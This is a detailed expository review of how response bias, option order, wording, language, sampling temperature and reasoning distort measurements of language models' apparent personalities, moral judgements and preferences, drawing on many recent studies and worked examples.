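Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5, "agree", to both. On the evidence of the first statement it is anxious. On the second it is calm, since agreeing there counts as a 2 for neuroticism. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait θ from the response bias *b* with the same algebra that separates a utility gap from a position premium:

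$$\theta=m+\tfrac12(x_f-x_r),\qquad b=\tfrac12(x_f+x_r)-m$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *x_f* is the average answer to statements that describe the trait, and *x_r* is the average answer to statements that describe its opposite. The model in the example has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with statements describing a trait agreed less with statements describing its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. For example, models that agreed more that they worry also agreed more that they keep cool. If the trait is independent of the bias toward agreeing with both kinds of statement, the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2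 of the variation in answers, where ρ is the correlation. This share is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

Some models tend to agree with the items and others tend to disagree, so "acquiescence" is the wrong name for this bias. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item.

The 81–90% describes differences between models, not the share of any one model's answer that is bias. If all 56 models had the same personality, even a small bias would explain all the variation between them. But most of the models had trait scores near the midpoint, so a strong shared personality is an unlikely explanation for the high percentage. Bias averaged 0.23 on the study's scale for the ten proprietary models, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person.

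When nearly all the statements in a questionnaire point the same way, this bias looks like a reliable trait. On such tests, models reached 0.85–0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent the answers within a test are. On balanced tests, alpha fell to around zero or below. Across 29 tests, the share of reversed statements correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency, compared with −0.41 for people. A questionnaire without reversed statements thus has the same flaw as a preference study that lists every pair in one fixed order.

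In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) asked 13 small open models to answer personality tests as five different characters. They combined five equivalent versions each of the character's description, the instruction, the statement and the answer symbols (1–5, I–V or a–e, for example). On one of the tests, a model's answers to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols had more effect than paraphrasing the statement. For many statements, the four changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of character did. Schwager and colleagues concede that the character descriptions may contain too little information about the traits being tested, which would make the effect of any change of wording look large by comparison.

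### "No" and doing nothing

In a yes/no dilemma, printing "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" doesn't change which choice each word stands for. To make the same choice a "yes" in one version and a "no" in another, a researcher has to reverse the question. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The friend waits for instructions in one version and is about to act in the other. The first two rows below paraphrase the questions from these versions. The third is a wording that the benchmark does not use.

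| Question | If the answer is "no" | Model that always says "no" | Model that always leaves things alone | Model that wants the suffering to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend kill the deer? | It goes on suffering | No | No | Yes |
| Will you stop your friend from killing it? | It dies | No | No | No |
| Will you let your friend go ahead? | It goes on suffering | No | Yes | Yes |

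The first question alone makes two of these imaginary models look opposed to killing the deer, and the second makes all three look in favour. Asking both identifies the two models whose answers don't depend on the outcome, and averaging their answers puts them at 50%. Only the third question shows whether such a model is biased towards the word "no" or towards inaction.

Lee and colleagues count "no" to both of the first two questions as omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. These are their results for six of the eight models:

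| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Random answers would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so two of the models were less consistent than chance. Gemini leaned towards "yes", so a model with a low rate of omission bias can still be affected by the framing.

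In these questions "no" always means inaction, so the figures don't separate omission bias from a bias towards the word "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) had earlier reported both biases. Lee and colleagues say that study found stronger omission bias in models than in people, but used only 13 pairs of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected their own 218 as hard cases, on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on these, 12% on a sample of the dilemmas they left out, and 17% on a sample of all the valid ones.

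### One trolley problem, several wordings

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked OpenAI models about both and concluded that models which reason before answering are more utilitarian, meaning more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save several.

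In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with different wordings. The original prompt begins, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asks for a yes or no and the number of deaths. One variant reverses the order of "Yes or No", another describes the scenario instead of naming it, and a third asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table shows the number of "yes" answers out of 100 for each wording.

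| Model and dilemma | Original | "No or Yes" | Scenario described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, trolley | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, footbridge | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |

Three of the five rows change by 69 points or more. The order of "yes" and "no" did not contribute to GPT-4o's change. When asked the original trolley question, the model refused 21% of the time and gave no clear answer another 48%. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o is willing to pull the lever, but that being asked for advice ("Should I…?") triggers a safety refusal that hides this.

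Two details do not fit that explanation well. GPT-4o said "yes" every time to the version with a full description, which is also a request for advice. When it answered the original question clearly, it said "no" slightly more often than "yes", 17% to 14%. If it had been willing to pull the lever but often refused to say so, its clear answers should have been mostly "yes". GPT-4o seems closer to undecided when asked for advice about a dilemma that is only named in the prompt.

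Asking whether an act is permissible is also different from asking whether someone should do it. A person can think it permissible to push the man without advising anyone to do it, so GPT-4o mini's jump from 7% to 92% is not necessarily inconsistent. Its answers on the trolley problem are more suspect, because it also said "yes" to a version that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Researchers who used only one wording would report this agreement bias as a utilitarian value.

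How a study counts refusals can change its result. On the original footbridge question, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, answered "no" 12% of the time and "yes" 2%. When Himmelreich changed the order of the options to "No or Yes", refusals fell to 52% and "no" rose to 46%. "Yes" stayed at 2%, but a study that leaves out refusals would report about 14% "yes" for the first order and 4% for the second. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when a model refused, the researchers instead asked it to choose one of the available options, which turned the refusal into a forced choice.

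Even the same wording did not always produce the same answers. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version was the same.

### Forced and open answers

Removing the options avoids order and label effects, but researchers disagree about how it affects measured values. *GYROval* reviews the evidence. Kabir and colleagues found that models resembled particular cultures more strongly when they could answer freely. In a small check on another benchmark, five of GPT-4's six free answers favoured neither side. A third study compared a values questionnaire with free answers about everyday situations. The two rankings of a model's values were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.04 over 14 cases.

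Researchers also have to sort free answers into categories before counting them, so part of the disagreement may come from how they score balanced replies. These replies are common, but a forced choice makes a model that would have answered "it depends" pick one option, which researchers then count as its value.

Khan and colleagues let a model say that it was indifferent between two outcomes. They report that, with this option, the main findings of *Utility Engineering* about how models value different groups did not replicate. This shows that the findings depend on forcing a choice, but the model may not have been truly indifferent, since models that judge summaries use an "Equal" option inconsistently.

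### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a survey in which respondents choose which of two groups should survive when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Takemoto gave language models thousands of these scenarios and reported that most models, like people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program did not distribute the attributes evenly between the two options. When the groups differed by gender, choosing "Case 1" favoured men in 75% of scenarios, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour men by three to one. Age, fitness and three other attributes were about as unevenly distributed. Each case number was always paired with the same action, either swerving or driving straight on.

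When Oh and Demberg relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its measured preferences reversed.

They then balanced the scenarios and counted how often an answer changed compared with the original prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
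| Labels swapped, scenarios in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "Better for you" instead of "for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

Mistral 7B changed 78% of its answers when the scenarios moved but only 10% when the labels moved, so it was following position. Oh and Demberg think instead that it prefers a particular label. Llama 3.1 70B was more sensitive to the labels.

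The models ran at temperature 0.6, so part of the 11% for Llama 3.1 70B may come from random sampling. Random sampling may also partly explain why this model kept its answer across all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios. Even a model that changed one answer in ten under each new version would keep the same answer across all 16 in only about a fifth of scenarios, if the changes were independent.

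Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold. Their results support this well for the three small models, but Llama 3.1 70B was fairly consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets. GPT-4 also showed several preferences in the balanced scenarios, though not always the ones Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg did not test GPT-4 with the reworded prompts.

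### Studies that find stable values

Moore and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers to questions about values were fairly consistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open questions. This seems to contradict the studies above, but those studies used different topics, models and measures.

Wording, like option order, affects close choices most. Lee and colleagues found more than twice as much omission bias in their hard dilemmas as in the others. Oh and Demberg found that models answered accurately under every prompt when one option killed people and the other spared them. A survey with many uncontroversial questions will therefore produce steadier answers than a set of dilemmas.

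Larger models are often, but not always, more stable. In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias. Schwager and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that the Llama and Qwen models became more stable with size, while the Ministral and Gemma models became less stable.

How sensitive a model appears to be may depend most on how sensitivity is measured. Hua and colleagues (2025) argue that counting exact matches makes models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. On a five-point scale, a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a changed answer even though the opinion is nearly the same. A ranking of models can also stay stable while their average answers change.

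*GYROval* (September 2026) gave 20 models 224 scenarios with two defensible choices, one more traditional or religious and the other more secular or independent. On average, the models made the secular or independent choice 57% of the time when they had to act for someone and 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour. The share also ranged from 55% for scientific topics to 76% for family matters. These changes alter more than the wording, and a person might also be more lenient when judging than when acting. The ranking of the models was more stable than chance would predict under every change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but models in the middle moved a lot, and gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on one of the two scales.

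A fixed position bias could produce some of this stability. The secular or independent choice was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the main test never swapped the options. A model that favours the second option would therefore score high in every role and on every topic, and its ranking would stay stable for a reason unrelated to its values. A pilot test found no substantial order effect, but the researchers kept no record of its size or the models it included.

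## Asking the same question in different languages

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because it replaces nearly every token and often changes the word order. Connotations also shift, because few words have an exact equivalent. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used two programs to translate 225 short phrases, such as the equivalents of "supporting" and "regarding", back into English. Only 70 of the 450 results matched the original wording, and another 129 were near-synonyms from the same list.

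A model may also answer differently because the language suggests a different reader. A question in Korean most likely comes from someone in Korea, and a model trained to be helpful may tailor its answer to that person. A changed answer can therefore result from a poor translation or from the model adjusting to a different reader.

### The translation check in "Utility Engineering"

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, then refitted the utilities and correlated the results. They report strong agreement between the languages in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They aimed for translations that kept the meaning and sounded natural, but they mention no independent check. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports similar stability for a 40-item human values questionnaire, with correlations between languages ranging from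 0.954 for Seed-1.6 to 0.991 for Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2.

As with rewording, the correlation can be high even when exchange rates change a lot. The problem may be worse for translation, because a new language is likely to affect only some outcomes, such as those about a particular country or religion. Suppose translation raises the utility of 20 such outcomes, out of the 500, by one standard deviation of the whole scale. One that started in the middle of the ranking would move past about a third of the others, but the correlation would still be about 0.98. The most striking exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* concern nationalities and religions, but the translation check does not report them for each language.

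### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, studied an earlier generation of models in German, Czech, Arabic, Chinese and English. The models' moral leanings differed between languages, but not necessarily in the way human opinions do. Two studies from 2024 used dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In one of them, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher gave five models 6,500 scenarios in ten languages and found that a single model's preferences varied with the language.

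The larger study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), used Google Translate to translate 460 scenarios into 107 languages and showed each one in both orders to 19 models. The team reviewed some of the translations in major languages and had crowd workers rate the quality in 44 languages. For each language, they calculated six preferences, such as how often a model spared the young over the old.

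The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. This measure combines all six preferences into one distance, so if these figures are in percentage points, a single preference typically varied by about 6 to 10 points. Jin and colleagues also tested five paraphrases in 14 languages with two Llama 3 models, and pairs of paraphrases produced the same answer 81% of the time. The two results use different measures, so they don't show whether language matters more than wording.

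Some of the variation may come from poor comprehension. In one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes chose to save animals over people, which it never did in the other languages. Georgian and Filipino speakers may make similar choices, but a model that often misunderstood the question would also choose to save people less consistently.

Jin and colleagues found that most models matched human preferences about as well in minor languages as in major ones. But a model could be more confused in minor languages and still match people as well. Human preferences in the data are moderate, while some models, such as GPT-4o mini, chose the same side almost every time. Confusion would move such a model's choices closer to an even split, and so often closer to human preferences.

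### Language beside model and wording

In the most direct comparison, Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A classifier trained on the for and against passages then measured where the neutral ones fell between them, so each model's neutral writing was compared with its own one-sided writing in the same language. Because the models wrote freely instead of choosing between options, option order can't affect the measured slant.

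Changing the language moved the neutral passages by 0.284 units on the study's scale. Replacing one word of the prompt with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved them by 0.163, and changing the model moved them by 0.085. The language effect was almost entirely specific to the topic, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

Language still accounted for only about 7% of the total variance, and the choice of model for about 1%. Another 88% was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. Each passage had its own prompt, but the prompts differed in genre and subtopic as well as wording, so the 88% does not measure the effect of paraphrase alone.

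The translations are the study's weak point. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases once, and other models checked the results. A judge model gave 88.9% of the 1,770 phrases its top score for equivalence, but it flagged 29 of the 225 words that set the tone, such as "supporting" or "questioning", as possibly reversing or altering the stance. One model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 on average with that of the other ten. This could mean that languages affect all the models alike, or that the models all reacted to the same quirks of translation. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate these explanations.

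*GYROval* found a much smaller effect. Eleven models answered its two-option scenarios in English and Russian, and their average scores on its two scales moved by 2.9 and 3.6 percentage points. The largest shift was 7.1 points, for DeepSeek v3.2. By comparison, switching the model's role from acting to judging moved the average by 22 points. The models' rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 on one scale and 0.79 on the other. The researchers confirmed that the English and Russian items corresponded one to one and compared their lengths, but reported no independent check that they meant the same thing.

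By contrast, an earlier study by the same group, with six models and five languages, found that answers often differed more between languages within one model than between models in one language. That study used shorter questions and a different theory of cultural values, so the size of the language effect seems to depend heavily on the content of the questions.

The language of a prompt can also affect choices about money. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether to accept between €0.10 and €1,000 in return for an inconvenience to the user. Switching from English to another language changed the answers far more than any other change to the prompt. The difference was largest for a Llama model, whose answers were barely affected by the other changes.

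### Error, or a different audience?

Variation between languages could be measurement error, meaning that the model has one set of preferences and translation distorts its answers. A researcher should then average over languages or treat the spread as uncertainty. Alternatively, the model may represent different populations, so that a question in Hindi elicits what it associates with Hindi speakers. In that case, the variation is part of the model's preferences in context, and averaging would mix answers to different questions.

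If models represented the speakers of each language accurately, their answers should move towards those speakers' own. Most of the evidence is against this:

- Amayuelas and colleagues found no match beyond chance between their language pattern and human cultural values.
- In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models agreed best with human moral judgements in English, even when the researchers compared each language with judgements from its own speakers.
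- Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had two models simulate the risky choices of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong. Prompts in Chinese produced less accurate answers than prompts in English.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found some support for the population reading. Models matched a country's survey answers better when asked in that country's language, but the correlation between matching the language and fitting the answers was weak. It was highest in EuroLLM, at 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance.

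These comparisons test whether a model is right about its audience, but a model could adjust to an audience and still be wrong about it. Researchers can test for such adjustment by naming the user's country in the prompt and varying the language separately. If the model uses language as a clue to where the user lives, language should affect its answers less once the prompt states the country.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran this test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table averages the results for the eight countries in the study where the local language was not English.

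| Language of the prompt | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.70 |
| Local language | 3.91 | 3.73 |

As the audience reading predicts, the local language made the advice more collectivist when the prompt named no country, but made almost no difference on average when it named one. Naming the country had a larger effect than using the local language, and it worked in either language.

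The evidence is fragile, however. The first cell contains only 30 answers. The last column shows only a small difference, but the local language lowered Claude's scores by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by the same amount. Neither result would remain significant after a correction for testing three models. The prompts came from Google Translate and were not checked, and the user's country was visible to the models that scored the advice, which may have influenced the scores.

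The results for Japan suggest that the models adjust to a stereotype. Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the survey questions that Jeripity Venkata used, at 4.07. Yet saying "I am from Japan" in English lowered the advice's score from 4.23 to 3.50. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) also reports that models had trouble matching Japan and China, although naming a country moved seven of eight models closer to the expected culture overall.

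The translations were better in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), because the researchers reused the questionnaires that people in each society had answered. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people would rate everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in various situations. In 16 societies, using the local language reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

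The team then tested every combination of four named societies and four languages. Prompts in languages other than English tended to make the predictions differ more between societies, but this brought them closer to the survey results in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers in either Arabic or English. Changing the prompt's language therefore brings out some of a model's knowledge of a population, but not reliably.

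English is not a neutral baseline either. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those the same models predicted for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its predictions for the United States. A preference study in English may therefore measure the answers a model would give to an American.

A model has good reason to consider where people live when it gives advice or makes predictions about a society. It has much less reason to do so when asked which state of the world it would itself prefer, so results from these studies may not carry over to utility scales. A direct test would be to ask the same preference questions in two independent translations per language, naming either no country, a country that matches the language, or one that doesn't. If answers differed as much between translations as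 between languages, error would be the better explanation for the language differences. If answers followed the named country in every language, the better explanation would be that the model adapts to its audience.

### Order effects in other languages

Option order can also matter more in one language than in another. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on exam questions in five languages. They placed the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured how much accuracy varied. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for four models that reasoned briefly before answering.

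| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

All four models look nearly unbiased in English, but three have a large bias in at least one other language, and which language varies by model. The letters always ran from A to D, so the test can't distinguish label bias from position bias. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) also covers five languages and concludes that position bias depends mainly on the model and only slightly on the language.

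According to *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), Labat and colleagues varied the option order, symbols and language of human-translated survey questions. No one seems to have published a measurement of how the position premium in pairwise preference questions changes with language.

Such a change could look like a difference in values, because averaging over the two orders weakens the measured preference more when the premium is larger. If the utility gap were 2 in both languages but the premium were 1 in English and 3 in Arabic, the preferred option's average share would be 84% in English and 63% in Arabic.

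## Sampling temperature, number of samples and room to reason

Two studies can ask identical questions in the same language and still report different preferences because they differ in temperature, in the number of answers collected per question, or in whether the model reasons before answering. Studies often change these settings together. For example, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Qwen model with reasoning on and off, but also used a different temperature for each mode (0.6 and 0.7), as the developer recommends.

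### Temperature changes the frequencies more than the ranking

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. Changing the number of answers per question affected the means more, at least in GPT-4o.

That correlation is a poor measure of how often the models chose each option. Doubling the temperature would halve every fitted utility, so the majorities would shrink while the correlation stayed perfect. For a utility gap of 1, average confidence would fall from 88% at temperature 0.5 to 62% at 2, though the model's preferences would be the same.

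The same pattern appears in real data. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) had a model choose between brands of nappies. At temperatures below 1, the leading brand won more often than its token probabilities implied, and above 1, market shares were more even. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reran its country comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The rankings of 15 countries correlated at 0.976 or more with those at temperature 1, and countries moved by an average of about half a place at most. But differences between contexts were significant in 25–31 of 60 tests at the lower temperatures, compared with 22 at temperature 1. Lower temperatures make choices more lopsided, so the same shift in preference is easier to detect.

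Ratios are safer measures of preference than choice frequencies because temperature can cancel out of a ratio. Buchanan and Foster, for example, calculate risk aversion by dividing a model's sensitivity to risk by its sensitivity to return. For open models, they use the logits from before temperature is applied, so temperature affects neither the estimate nor its precision.

In theory no temperature can remove a position bias, and experiments support this. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) asked six judges to pick a score from a list and varied the order of the scores. The position bias was about the same at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. In *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of which tool a model picks when several would do the job, higher temperatures made the most extreme choice rates less extreme but did not change the overall pattern.

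*PriceBench* (2026), which studies how models weigh price, quality and brand when making bookings, retested five models that had chosen almost entirely by position at temperature 0. At 0.7, four of them still did. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, followed position less, but price explained little of what it chose. The study concludes that sampling "adds noise to a slot habit, it does not surface preferences". The size of the premium can explain why preferences did appear at temperature 1 in the colour experiments of Yin and colleagues but not here. With a gap of 1 and a premium of 6, the averaged share at temperature 0.7 is 50.04%, which no realistic number of samples would distinguish from indifference. The four models may therefore have weak preferences that the test could not detect.

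### Temperature compared with the choice of model

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) compares temperature with other influences in nine open-weight models. Each model stated a probability for every option in a list of 300 airports to fly to, restaurants or household products, rather than choosing between pairs. The table shows how far the stated probabilities for airports moved after various changes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap).

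| Change | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Summer trip instead of winter | 0.10 |
| Describing the traveller | 0.13 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Departure from a regional airport instead of a hub | 0.31 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B instead of 405B | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B instead of 70B | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B instead of 405B | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. They concede that the difference between the two larger Llama models is too close in size to the largest prompt effects to separate them. A bigger problem is that the prompt changes in the table describe a different traveller or trip, so the answer ought to change. For true paraphrases and shuffled lists, the researchers report only that summary figures, such as the highest probability, varied by about 10% on average. This suggests small effects, but these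 figures aren't on the same scale as the divergences.

The evidence on temperature is clearer. Repeated answers from one model largely agreed on the five most likely destinations, with an average overlap of 0.93 at temperature 0.2 and 0.81 at 1.0, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between the Llama 70B and 405B models was only 0.12. Differences between models were smaller in the Qwen and Mistral families (0.14–0.28), although those figures come from a single departure airport. Llama's range, measured the same way, was 0.17–0.33.

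The probabilities a model states can also differ greatly from how often it chooses each option. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times to name one destination from Indianapolis, it named Chicago O'Hare every time at temperature 0.2 and 97% of the time at 1.0. When it stated probabilities instead, it gave its top five destinations a combined total of only 46–58%. Findings about stated probabilities therefore may not carry over to forced choices.

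### Repeatable answers

Jee and Shaw tested whether models gave the same answer when asked about the same pair of films ten times at temperature 0. On average, 95.9–100% of the answers matched the majority answer for the pair, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models never changed an answer in 400 calls.

Agreement across repeated samples shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that it measures a preference. Suppose a model chooses between two films ten times and always answers "A". If the films stay in the same order, its agreement score is 100%. If the order is shuffled each time, the score averages about 62%, the same as the average share of the more common side in ten coin flips. Only the shuffled version tests whether the model's answer depends on the film.

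The main film study did shuffle the order of the options, and its answers look less repeatable than those in the repeat test. The lowest held-out accuracy was 69%, which was at least 82% of the maximum that the model's consistency allowed. That maximum was therefore at most 84%, well below the 95.9% in the repeat test. Changes of order are a likely reason. The main study also used more closely matched films, but at temperature 0 that alone should rarely make a model contradict itself. A model can be repeatable and still be sensitive to order. Haiku was perfectly repeatable on films, but in the money experiment of Rios-Sialer and colleagues it changed its choice in at least 77% of pairs when the options swapped places and no time horizon was given.

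Repeating a question at temperature 0 adds almost no information, because the model gets the same prompt and picks the same top-scoring token. Ten identical answers therefore amount to one observation. Treating them as independent would give a 10–0 result with a misleading p-value of 0.002. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* therefore asked each question once per order at temperature 0.

A few answers still vary at temperature 0, which Huang and colleagues attribute to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. These answers vary because the scores of "A" and "B" are nearly equal, which doesn't mean the two options are equally good. If being listed first adds 3 to an option's score, the answer varies when the second option is better by about 3, and is consistently "A" when the options are equally good.

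### What ten answers per order can detect

At temperature 1, repeated answers are separate random draws, and their number sets the precision. Suppose a model chooses *x* with probability *p*₁ when it is first and *p*₂ when it is second, and a study collects *n* answers in each order. The standard error of the averaged share is

$$SE=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With ten answers per order and an even split, the standard error of an option's share is 11 percentage points. A study can reject indifference at the usual 5% significance level only if at least 15 of the 20 answers favour the same option. The table shows how strong a preference must be for a study to detect it four times out of five, if there is no position premium.

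| Answers per order | Standard error at an even split | Share needed | Utility gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2 points | 80% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 5.0 points | 64% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 points | 60% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 54% | 0.2 |

A premium increases the utility gap needed for ten answers per order to reach 15 out of 20 as often. If the premium is 3, the gap must be about 3.3. Differences between conditions are even harder to detect. For a single pair near an even split, the shares must differ by about 31 points between two wordings, or about 44 points between the two orders, to be significantly different.

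These limits apply to individual pairs. A fitted scale pools many pairs, so if an outcome appears in 50 pairs with 20 answers each, its utility is estimated from 1,000 answers. This is how the fits of Mazeika and colleagues can agree so closely even though ten answers give little information about any one pair.

For a fixed number of answers, using more wordings is better than repeating the same one, because repetition does not reduce errors common to all the answers. Suppose changing the wording typically moves the percentage of answers that choose an option by 10 points. Twenty answers to one wording then have a total standard error of 15 points, and even a million answers would still leave an error of 10 points. Asking each of ten wordings twice, once in each option order, also takes 20 answers but lowers the error to 11.6 points.

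Reading token probabilities avoids most of the sampling noise. In the nappy experiment, the probabilities and the sampled choices gave nearly the same average share over 1,000 runs at temperature 1, but the sampled choices varied much more from run to run.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning reduced order effects in Jayarao and colleagues' judging experiment. The table shows how often Qwen 3 4B gave the same verdict after the two responses swapped places.

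| Type of task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Average | 83.4% | 91.3% |

The small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, is unlikely to explain the 20-point gain. The gain was largest on reasoning tasks, where the model's accuracy also rose from 77% to 96%. Working out the right answer gives the model a basis for choosing other than position, but a question of pure preference has no right answer.

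On investment portfolios, by contrast, asking for an explanation before the answer increased the position premium in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. Dividing each premium by the model's sensitivity to expected return gives the value of the first position in percentage points of return, with the risk term held fixed.

| Model | Premium, no reasoning | Premium, with reasoning | Worth in return, no reasoning | Worth in return, with reasoning |
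|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

Some growth in the premium is expected, because an explanation that already favours one portfolio makes the final letter nearly certain and enlarges all the log-odds. The conversion to return corrects for this, and position still mattered 1.6 to 3.2 times as much as before. The two studies differ in the type of reasoning as well as the task. Qwen 3 4B used a reasoning mode that its developer had trained, while Buchanan and Foster only asked for an explanation. All five models are small, so neither result shows what reasoning does in the largest current models.

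More reasoning does not always reduce bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a measure of gpt-oss-20b's position bias on one dataset fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

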